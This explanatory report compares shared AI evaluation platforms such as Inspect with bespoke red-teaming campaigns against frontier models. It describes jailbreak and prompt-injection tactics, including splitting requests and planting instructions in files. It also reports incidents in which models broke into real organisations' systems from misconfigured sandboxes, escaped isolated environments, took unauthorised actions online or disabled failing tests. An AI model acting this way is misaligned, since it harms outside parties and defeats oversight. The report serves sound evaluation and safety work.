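# Reusable evaluation platforms and bespoke red-teaming for frontier AI models: cost, coverage and timeliness

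## The two approaches and the terms of the comparison

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train such models, and their customers use the same model to write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs. This breadth makes a model hard to check, because nobody can list in advance everything users will ask of it, and some of the abilities people pay for, such as finding flaws in software, would also help criminals. Developers, governments and independent organisations therefore run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined person can make it do. The two main approaches are to run standardised tests repeatedly on shared infrastructure and to design a new adversarial campaign for a single model.

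### Frontier models and the decisions that tests inform

Definitions of a frontier model differ. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses the term for models with cutting-edge capabilities, a standard that changes with every release. The network brings together nine countries and the European Union to work on testing methods. *California SB 53* (2025) sets a fixed threshold: a frontier model is any broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training. A company can calculate that number before training starts, but the threshold will become outdated, and the law requires a state department to review the definition every year from 2027.

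Testing before release lets the developer change the model in response to the results. If the model proves very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may add safeguards, technical measures that stop users from getting harmful help. If the model lies or does things nobody asked it to do, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quoted Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in September 2026 on how developers test, fix and test again before they decide on release.

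Testing after release matters because a model's abilities depend partly on the tools and methods people use with it, so they can change even if the model itself does not. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, lists events that could call for a new test: the developer connects the model to web search, lets customers train it further, or increases the amount of text it can take in at once. Outsiders can also change what people can get a model to do by publishing better software for running models as agents or a new way around safeguards.

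Regulation now draws on the same results. California requires large developers to publish how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. By the day of release, they must also publish summaries of those assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. That involvement can range from a few days' use of the model to embedded assessors who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that the law classes as posing systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The same clause therefore requires both approaches, but it does not specify how much of each is enough.

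### Benchmark evaluations and red-teaming exercises

The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in December 2024 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the usual starting point for distinguishing the two approaches. According to the Forum, benchmark evaluations measure a model's capabilities against standardised criteria, so that evaluators can compare results at scale, over time and across models. Other people can repeat these evaluations, which typically run automatically, though humans grade some of them.

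The Frontier Model Forum bases its definition of red-teaming exercises on a 2023 US executive order, which *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes at length: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". That wording alone would fit many benchmarks, but the Forum adds that red-teamers imitate a particular kind of attacker and look for the harm that remains possible. Its companion brief on biology describes these exercises as "dynamic, adversarial, and interactive". "Interactive" is probably the most useful of the three words, because a red-teamer's next move depends on the model's last answer, while a benchmark's questions stay the same however the model responds.

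The Forum also names controlled trials, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without. These trials measure the model's effect on people rather than the model alone, so they are mostly outside this comparison.

It helps to distinguish a test's method from its objective. A maximal-capability evaluation is meant to find the upper limit of a dangerous ability, usually before the developer adds safeguards. A safeguard evaluation tests what remains possible with safeguards in place, and the developer should repeat it when the safeguards change or the model gains a new tool. Either objective can call for a benchmark, a red-teaming exercise or both.

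In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) present eight lessons from Microsoft's internal red team, which had tested more than 100 AI products. One is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking", because a benchmark measures harms somebody has already thought of, whereas a new ability may bring a harm for which no test items exist yet. They see the methods as complementary, since a problem that red-teamers find can become the subject of the next benchmark. Programs can now also generate attacks in bulk and score the responses, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes such automated approaches as blurring the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking. The Forum's distinction is therefore a starting point that will need refining.

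### One question, tested twice

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

A reusable evaluation platform might begin with a benchmark of 500 tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, run the same way on many models. Some tasks could be written questions. Others could be what security trainers call "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These exercises are well suited to automatic scoring because the model either produces the text or does not.

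A language model only produces text, so to attempt such a task it needs a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code that turn the model into an agent. The scaffold passes the model's commands to the practice computer, returns the output, handles errors and prompts the model for the next step. One complete attempt by the agent at one task is a rollout (the International Network calls it a trial). A model's behaviour varies between attempts, so evaluators usually run several for each task. For example, four attempts at each of 500 tasks make 2,000 rollouts.

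Suppose the agent solves 90 of the tasks. The evaluators read the transcripts and notice that it often misunderstood the instructions or stopped early. They reword the prompt and allow the agent more time to reason, and it then solves 160. This work, called elicitation, aims to bring out the best performance a model is capable of on a test. It matters here because a serious attacker would make the same effort. But if the evaluators adjust the prompt on the same tasks they report, the prompt may suit those tasks and little else, which would make the score misleading. The International Network suggests keeping a handful of items for first experiments, about 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. With 500 tasks, that would leave 100 to 150 for the final score, although the network offers the split as a rule of thumb and a large test set may not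 need so big a share for tuning.

An evaluation platform is a set of reusable software, tasks and procedures for running many evaluations on many models. It lets a developer repeat its evaluations on the next model without rebuilding them.

A red-teaming campaign is a time-limited effort by people or programs to make one particular model or system fail, adapting their attempts as they learn. Suppose the developer also hires a team of security specialists for two weeks. They first ask the model outright for attack code and get a refusal. They then split the request into innocent-looking parts, or plant instructions in a file that the model will read. Each day, they build on what partly worked the day before. The AI Security Institute uses two versions of such probing. In one, experts work through defined steps of a scenario, such as a specific crime. In the other, they start from a broad goal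 and explore how far they can get with the model's help.

The developer can use the 500 tasks to calculate a rate and compare it with the rate for last year's model. The red-teaming campaign shows specific ways the model could lead to harm, with transcripts and an expert's opinion of how serious each one is.

### Four layers that can be shared or made to order

"Reusable" and "bespoke" sound like descriptions of a whole test. It is more accurate to apply them to four layers separately.

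| Layer | What it contains | Reusable form | Bespoke form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Code that queries the model, runs rollouts and writes logs | An open-source framework that many evaluators share | A script that a team writes to attack one product |
| Tasks | Questions or targets, with their scoring rules | The 500 fixed tasks | Attacks the team invents after seeing the model's responses |
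| Procedure | Rules on access, prompts, number of attempts, elicitation and grading | One written protocol for every model | A plan the team revises daily |
| Stored results | Transcripts, scores and the settings behind them | Records in a common format, open to later analysis | A findings report for one developer |

Engineers already distinguish evaluation software from the tasks it runs. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 examples of this software, commonly called evaluation harnesses. It explains that the benchmark defines what to evaluate and the harness determines how. A sound scoring rule still gives unreliable numbers if the software is fragile. One widely used example of this software is the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source framework with ready-made parts for prompts, tools, conversations and grading, to which others can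 add their own. In this literature, "harness" sometimes also means the scaffold around a single agent.

Sharing one layer does not standardise the rest. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes how different parties, using different evaluation software, reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the language model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

Batzner and colleagues have built a common record format for evaluation results and a public repository that takes in output from several frameworks, along with scores from papers and leaderboards. Each record can include who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and the individual answers. Stored results are useful in safety work for relative capability assessments, in which evaluators judge a new model's risk by comparing it with models they tested earlier (Frontier Model Forum,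 *Frontier Capability Assessments*, 2025). Evaluators can make this comparison only if the earlier results were kept in a form they can still interpret.

Procedure is the easiest layer to overlook. The International Network defines an evaluation protocol as the full set of operational procedures, from the choice of items to the scoring of outputs. Much of a protocol can be reused even when some details cannot. The AI Security Institute writes and reviews its experiments, and even drafts of its reports, before it begins work on a model, but leaves the final prompts and settings open because they depend on the model.

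*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project for testing agents at scale, illustrates the layers. Common software runs tasks from registries in isolated environments, a locked subset fixes which tasks count, and the system stores a record of every trial. The evaluators ran eight models on the same tasks, each with a scaffold common to all the models and one native to that model, for a total of 16 configurations.

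An evaluation can be reusable in some layers and bespoke in others. Microsoft's red-teamers run much of their work through PyRIT, an open-source framework that Bullwinkel and colleagues say supplies prompt collections, automated attack strategies and scoring tools. The software is reusable, but people still choose the targets and judge the harm afresh for each product. A developer whose new model can operate a phone might also write 40 tasks for that ability alone, then run them on the same platform as its other evaluations. It might keep the tasks private, partly to prevent contamination, the leak of test material into a model's training data.

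### Cost, coverage and timeliness

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated benchmarks particularly where an organisation is short of time, expertise or resources, but adds that they cannot meet every objective. A fair comparison of the two approaches requires exact definitions of the terms.

Cost is the money and expert time spent per usable result. Money and hours are best kept as separate figures, because a developer with plenty of money may still be unable to find an available specialist in, say, industrial control systems. Both figures include writing the tasks, eliciting performance, running the model, grading and reading transcripts. A result is usable if the people making the decision can tell what the evaluators did and have reason to trust it. The 2,000 rollouts in the example produce one result, a score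 that is perhaps broken down by type of attack. If a broken tool spoils the run, they use the same money and time but produce no result. For a campaign, a usable result may be an attack that somebody else can reproduce, or a failure to find one if the team recorded what it tried and for how long.

Coverage is the share of relevant failures that a method could reveal. If F is the set of failures that would matter to the decision, and R is the part of F that the method is able to expose, then

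coverage = |R| / |F|,

where the bars stand for the number of failures in each set. The definition concerns reach and not luck. If none of the 500 tasks involves deceiving an employee over the phone, no number of rollouts will expose a failure of that kind. A count of tasks is therefore a poor substitute for coverage, since 500 variations on one break-in may reach less than 50 varied tasks. The awkward part is that nobody has a full list of F. Evaluators have to argue for coverage indirectly, from an account of who might attack and how, or by checking whether a method catches failures they already know about.

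Timeliness is whether the result arrives before the decision it should inform, judged yes or no for each decision. A result has arrived when the decision-makers have a checked version of it, so the time counted includes arranging access, setting up, reviewing and reporting as well as the test itself. If the two-week campaign starts ten days before launch, its full findings will miss the release decision but may still be in time for a change to the safeguards a month later. The 500 tasks might run overnight and still miss the launch if somebody has to write them first.

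## How a reusable evaluation platform works

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework, is a useful example because many evaluators outside the institute have adopted it. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, switched from its own evaluation software to Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, has built its cloud platform on it.

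### One test, from dataset to log

The UK AI Security Institute's documentation includes a small worked example based on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a person can recognise that someone else holds a false belief.

The dataset is a table with an input column and a target column. In one row, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The input ends with the question of where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the target is "pantry". For questions with no single right wording, the target can hold guidance for the grader instead. Another evaluator can test a new model on the same table by changing one argument in the command, or add rows without changing anything else.

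The solver is the procedure that turns an input into an answer. The simplest solver sends the prompt to the model and collects the output. The Sally-Anne example chains three solvers, which ask the model to reason step by step, call the model, and have it criticise its own answer. Because the solver is separate from the dataset, an evaluator can remove the self-criticism step and run the same questions again to see how much that step contributed. A solver can also be a whole agent scaffold, including one written for other software. Inspect has a solver that gives the task to a person, which lets evaluators collect a human baseline under similar conditions.

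The Sally-Anne questions need only text, but a capture-the-flag exercise also needs tools and a sandbox. Inspect comes with tools, which are functions the model can call, for running code, editing text, searching the web and operating a computer. Evaluators can also write their own tools and set rules for approving individual tool calls. The model's commands run in the sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so a bad command damages a disposable machine and not the evaluator's own. Once a team has built a practice network and written down its configuration, other teams can start a fresh copy for every rollout.

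The scorer then compares the final output with the target. For a captured flag, matching the text is enough. In the Sally-Anne test the model may answer in a paragraph, so the example uses a language model to grade it. Sharing the scorer is as important as sharing the questions, because two teams with different scorers could grade an answer like "she would probably try the pantry" differently.

Finally, Inspect writes a log, which evaluators can open in a viewer to read individual samples as well as the overall score. A later evaluator can use it to answer new questions without running the model again. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, give a statistical method that depends on having these individual answers. Suppose model A gets 70 per cent of 400 questions right and model B gets 66 per cent. With only the two totals,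 the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) ≈ 3.3 percentage points,

so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to +10.5 points, and the gap could easily be chance. With the individual answers, an evaluator can instead take the difference d between the two models' scores on each question and calculate

SD_d / √N,

where SD_d is the standard deviation of those differences and N is the number of questions. If A alone was right on 26 questions and B alone on 10, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points. The interval becomes roughly 1 to 7 points, which is reasonable evidence that A is better on this kind of question.

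### Keeping the library in working order

Abbas and her co-authors maintain Inspect Evals, a public library of tests written for Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute started it with the London non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been privately writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the code without peer review. The library began with dozens of evaluations, had more than 70 by 2025 and now has more than 200. The maintainers change it often, and the institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026) reached version 0.30.0 on 23 November 2026, two months after version 0.22.0.

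Much of the early growth came from volunteers. Abbas and colleagues organised them into five-week cohorts, with one technical project manager overseeing five to ten engineers. Each volunteer first wrote a plan covering the scope, scoring and checks for a benchmark, and the manager and a peer reviewed it before coding began. Automated tests then checked the basic functions. People also read logs to confirm that a strong model or a human could complete the tasks, because a broken tool can make a capable model look weak.

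The main check on a new implementation is whether it reproduces published scores. The maintainers run frontier models on part of the dataset and look for agreement within 5 per cent. Larger gaps are fairly common, often because the original authors did not publish details such as the exact model endpoint or the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Contributors should run the full dataset where they can, but many settle for a random subset, capped at $100 or 10 to 20 per cent of the items, which can miss a rare bug. Whenever an evaluation is updated, someone has to repeat the manual tests, which the maintainers describe as a substantial burden.

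They also had to decide how often to repeat each question, since a model may answer it correctly once and wrongly the next time. Their method is to run 100 random questions ten times each and find the smallest number of repeats, K, for which

E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄).

The left side is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, divided by the number of repeats. The right side is the variance between the questions' average scores. If the two variances are 0.10 and 0.12, for example, the noise from the model's inconsistency in a single run is almost as large as the real variation between questions. Ten repeats cut that noise to 0.01, and further repeats would reduce it only slightly.

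The library now accepts code only from contributors its maintainers have approved in advance. Anyone else can add a link to their own implementation to a public register. This should make the library easier to maintain, but it leaves more of the upkeep to each test's author, and users may have less assurance about tests hosted elsewhere. Arcadia Impact, which runs the project, has also asked for $50,000 in bridge funding to keep it going, even though it names METR, the research organisation RAND and the US government's testing centre among the library's users.

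A library of tests still needs machines and access to models. The institute's Engineering Playbook, which it released in 2026 after two years of building its own systems, divides this infrastructure into five parts:

- *Evaluate* is the testing framework, meaning Inspect itself.
- *Isolate* covers sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- *Connect* sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, and keeps track of usage and spending.
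- *Run* provides each researcher's working machine, data and computing power.
- *Scale* covers hosting the largest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on supercomputers.

Evaluators can adopt any part without the others. The UK AI Security Institute wrote the guide because every team that attempted serious evaluation was building most of this from scratch, and few documented it.

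### The standard procedure

Even with good software, an evaluator must decide which test to run and what the score means. Two recent documents set out a procedure for this. NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, released in January 2026, divides evaluation into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in its own guidance, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) dates to 24 July 2026. The network's guidance is mainly for third-party evaluators, bodies outside the developer that test its models, and does not cover how to interpret results.

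An evaluator who follows the approach of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science starts with an objective, for instance to assess whether a model would help criminals break into computers. The evaluator then defines the construct, which is the specific ability the test should measure. "Finding and exploiting a flaw in a web application without human help" is a better construct than "hacking", which is too vague. The evaluator should score finding and exploiting separately.

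The evaluator then chooses a benchmark by surveying existing tests, reading some of their items and recording whether each test measures the construct directly or only something related to it. A test is of little use for comparing frontier models if it is saturated, meaning that the top models' scores are too similar to separate them. The network also warns that choosing to grade automatically can push evaluators towards abilities that a program can easily score. In capture-the-flag exercises, for example, checking a flag is simple, but a real break-in may depend more on staying unnoticed or deceiving an employee.

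The evaluator then writes the protocol. Elicitation may change the protocol's prompts and model settings, so the evaluator should record every setting tried, including discarded ones. The evaluator should also state whether the model's safeguards were on. The network advises starting with small runs to catch bugs before spending money on a full one. The logs from the full run should include the model version, the company serving the model and the exact version of the test code.

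Evaluators debug throughout the process. They should read transcripts, especially of failed runs, because a refusal or a badly formatted answer can look like a lack of ability. They should also compare early results with published scores, since a provider may be serving a degraded copy of the model. Other errors can make a model look more capable than it is, such as when it finds the answers online or disables a test it was failing.

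Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, argues that the NIST draft gives too little weight to repeated runs. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, whereas the comment asks NIST to make several runs per task a basic requirement. The argument is particularly strong for misuse, because a criminal can retry a failed task. If one model always solves the same 70 per cent of tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 70 per cent chance of solving each task, a single run would score both at about 70 per cent. With three attempts per task, a criminal would still get 70 per cent from the first model but about 97 per cent from the second (1 − 0.3³).

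### When to standardise and when to adapt

The network's guidance distinguishes between generating outputs and evaluating them. Evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from the grading. How far they should standardise the prompts and settings that produce the outputs depends on what they want to learn.

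A company choosing a model for an existing product should keep its prompt fixed if it wants to know which model works best with that prompt. A government that wants to know the most a model could do for a hacker should adapt the prompt and tools to each model, because a poor result with an unsuitable prompt is weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested two scaffolds on the same web-browsing tasks. Anthropic's Claude models did better with BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so an evaluator who standardised on either scaffold would have favoured one company's models. The researchers also built a general-purpose scaffold that worked across several benchmarks. Specialised scaffolds beat it in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a software-repair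 test.

Adapting an evaluation to each model makes it hard to equalise effort. If a team spends three weeks tuning prompts and scaffolds for one model and two days on another, some of the difference in scores reflects the team's time. The Inspect Evals maintainers chose not to tune at all when they compare models, because nobody can explore every prompt and scaffold. They acknowledged that default prompts may suit some models better than others. This is a sensible choice for a public evaluation library, but such scores should not settle whether a model is too dangerous to release.

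The network's guidance does not cover red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps its users ("uplift"), tests of how models tend to behave, or agentic evaluations. The network considers many of its practices relevant to agentic evaluations, though, and refers readers to NIST's draft, which covers agents. Standard procedure is therefore most settled for fixed questions with automatic grading, while many of the most worrying risks involve agents or determined attackers. The gap is narrowing in places. In November 2026 NIST opened comments on a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" is the US administration's abbreviation for AI.

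### What one platform's logs contained

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a shared platform for testing AI agents. To connect an agent, a developer writes one function that takes a task and returns an answer. The platform starts an isolated machine for each task, records every call to the model, collects the output and shuts the machine down. Running hundreds of machines at once cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. Kapoor and colleagues used the platform for 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks.

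They then searched the logs with Docent, a program that uses a language model to find behaviours the user describes in transcripts. In one search, covering three benchmarks, they looked for environment faults such as a crashed browser or a missing file.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Environment fault in failed tasks | Environment fault in successful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Finding information on the web | 56% | 2% |
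| SciCode | Programming scientific methods | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench | Reproducing published research | 40% | 11% |

Agents would not necessarily have solved 40 or 50 per cent of the failed tasks on a sound platform, because an agent that got past a broken browser might then have made a mistake of its own. The researchers did not have the computing budget to replay runs with the faults corrected. The AssistantBench contrast is also partly a matter of definition, since that search looked for runs that ended without a final answer. People checked samples of Docent's flags from other searches and agreed with 87 to 100 per cent of them, but nobody measured how many faults it missed. Even so, scores on these benchmarks clearly depend on the test environment as well as the model.

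TAU-bench includes tasks that simulate customer service for an airline. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38 per cent of them. This is probably because the correct outcome of many tasks is to leave the booking database unchanged, which an idle agent achieves without understanding the request. A score of 45 per cent is therefore only seven percentage points higher than the score for doing nothing.

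The other problem was that an agent scaffold from the benchmark's official repository gave models sample conversations to learn from, and the file of samples contained real test items. Kapoor and colleagues found this only after spending about $1,000 on runs with the scaffold. They excluded all results from those runs, and according to Hugging Face, the scaffold was removed from the leaderboard in December 2025.

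One model provider replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so results from before and after the switch were not comparable. Some agents stopped without reporting an error when they hit a provider's usage limit, and the benchmark counted these runs as wrong answers.

### Whether sharing spreads faults or helps to fix them

Sharing evaluation code also spreads its faults. Anyone who used the official TAU-bench scaffold also got the leak. Kapoor and colleagues depended on a logging library with a bug that took months to resolve, even though they were in direct contact with its engineers. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own work, warning that a central library could become a single point of failure and spread its errors across the research community.

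Their main quality check might not catch such an error. It compares a new implementation's score with the published one, so if the original test contains leaked answers, a faithful copy will reproduce the inflated score and pass. Similarly, two evaluators who run the same code and get the same result have not confirmed each other's work as two independent teams would, because an error in the code would affect both results.

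Yet private code is not obviously safer. The organisations that used to write their own versions of each benchmark presumably made mistakes too, and outsiders had little chance of finding them. The leaderboard's creators found the leak because they kept complete logs in one format and could search them all at once. While running their evaluations, they also fixed faults in two widely used libraries, which benefited everyone else who used them.

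On balance, shared infrastructure makes faults easier to find and fix, but only if somebody reads the logs. Fixing the code does not correct scores that people have already published, though version numbers help readers work out which of those scores came from the faulty code. For a test whose result could determine whether a developer releases a dangerous model, it would be worth paying a second team to write its own version of at least part of it.

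### Containment as a fixed cost

A fault in a sandbox can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. Anthropic described four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The company was running capture-the-flag exercises without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard when measuring what a model can do. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environments connected, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

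Anthropic found that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It also concluded that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. All four incidents occurred in tests from the same outside partner and involved four different models, so reusing one supplier's environments repeated the risk with each model.

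Anthropic could search for other cases because it had stored transcripts. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed others. The company identified a fourth while gathering material for METR, which is investigating independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Disconnecting a test environment from the internet does not remove every risk. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions an OpenAI disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Some tests also need a live connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Evaluators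 running such tests need to define which systems the model may access, monitor what it does and be able to stop it.

The UK AI Security Institute advises making sandboxes more secure as models grow more capable and the stakes of a test rise. Securing a sandbox is mostly a fixed cost for a platform, because the engineering takes much the same effort for ten tasks as for ten thousand. Some of the work recurs because a safe configuration can later change. Before each run, for example, an evaluator can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. A red-teaming team that gives an agent tools needs the same protection, and if it cannot borrow a platform's sandbox, it must build and check one within its own budget.

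## How a bespoke red-teaming campaign works

A red-teaming campaign can borrow a platform's sandboxes and logs, but its organisers have to decide for themselves who the imagined attacker is and what counts as a successful attack. Making these choices themselves helps them find flaws nobody had thought to test for, but it also makes their results hard to compare with anyone else's.

### Choosing an attacker and arranging access

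The organisers start with a threat model, which describes who might use the AI model to cause harm and how. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that evaluators often leave this attacker undefined, which makes their results hard to interpret. Zhang proposes describing the attacker by six attributes before testing begins: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Organisers would need different campaigns for a beginner with a weekend to spare and a criminal group with paid staff and six months, even if both want to break into the same company. Security professionals can stand in for the group, but their success would reveal little about what the beginner could do. For beginners, the AI Security Institute suggests using prompts recorded from real inexperienced users.

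The organisers then need an access agreement with the developer. The institute asks for both the version that the public will use and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers use the helpful-only version to learn what the model can do, and the public version to learn what the safeguards let through. The institute also wants technical discussions with the developer's evaluators. It mentions guarantees that the developer will not log the tests as one way to keep the tests protected.

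A developer can decline to give outside testers access. Anthropic did not give the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time the company had left the institute out. In November 2026 the institute was again among the outside testers of the next version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

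The threat model also determines whom to recruit. For a biology exercise on Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic formed teams of three: a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. Specialists are scarce and full expert red-teaming can take several weeks, so the AI Security Institute reserves it for models that show a large jump in ability or that did something worrying in quicker tests.

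### From the first probe to the retest

Testers usually begin by trying many approaches briefly. If the model refuses a question in one setting and answers it in another, they next try to find out what caused the difference. Good testers also record the approaches they abandon, so that others can tell what the campaign covered.

They then have to grade what they found. A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and some provide nothing that a web search would not. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. Graders consider how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack and how easily someone could discover it. If it adds nothing to existing tools, the grade is 0 regardless of the other factors.

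The company illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A severity grade therefore needs a date, and an old grade may mislead.

The last steps are to report the finding, fix the flaw and test again. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way to get Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released, to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and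 blocks risky exchanges. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and access returned on 1 July.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests, so a retest should check ordinary use as well as the original attack. It should also include variations on the attack, since a fix for one technique may not stop similar ones.

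### Testing safeguards against misuse

Some campaigns test whether safeguards prevent misuse, some have experts probe the model for dangerous abilities, and some use controlled trials to measure uplift, the help a model gives its users.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for vetted customers and has looser ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two describes three outside campaigns against Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. In the table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and "dual-use" describes questions whose answers could help with either defence or attack.

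| Tester | Effort | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | A working exploit for a publicly known flaw | 11 candidate breaks, but no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 manual and automated prompts | Output that an attacker could use | None |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker, with 200 questions and 24 pieces of flawed code | Useful answers and working exploits | Useful answers to 2 dual-use questions, and no working exploits |

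Anthropic reviewed the 11 candidate breaks and concluded that Fable 5.1 had given only help that company policy allows. In four of them, the testers produced a working exploit, but a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps. The number of successful attacks could be 11, 4 or 0, depending on whether one counts the testers' reports, working exploits or policy breaches. Anthropic also disputed an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5 in June, shortly after that model's launch, SecurityWeek reported.

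Organisers can reduce such disputes by defining success in advance. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests a set of Anthropic's safeguards, red-teamers had to find one approach that drew detailed answers to eight harmful questions. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of an answer from the same model without safeguards. The rule is clear, although a stricter test of the safeguards could just as reasonably have set the threshold at 30 per cent.

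### Expert probing for dangerous capability

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also asked specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence to test what the model could do without its safeguards. Each developed a catastrophic scenario with the model's help and rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insight comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median score was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0.

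With so few experts, one person's score matters a lot. The third chemist may have chosen a harder problem, been less skilled at prompting or marked more strictly.

A second exercise, run with Frontier Design Group, was fixed at 16 hours. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, planned how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise did not measure the model's effect because every team had it.

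Experts can also notice errors that other people would miss. In the red-teaming sessions, reviewers found calculations that were off by a factor of ten or more and figures that the model stated confidently but had guessed. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them into their plans.

### Controlled uplift trials

An uplift trial provides the comparison that the rice exercise lacked. The best-known example in laboratory biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without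 safety classifiers.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that modelled the production of a virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and registered the main outcome in advance. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

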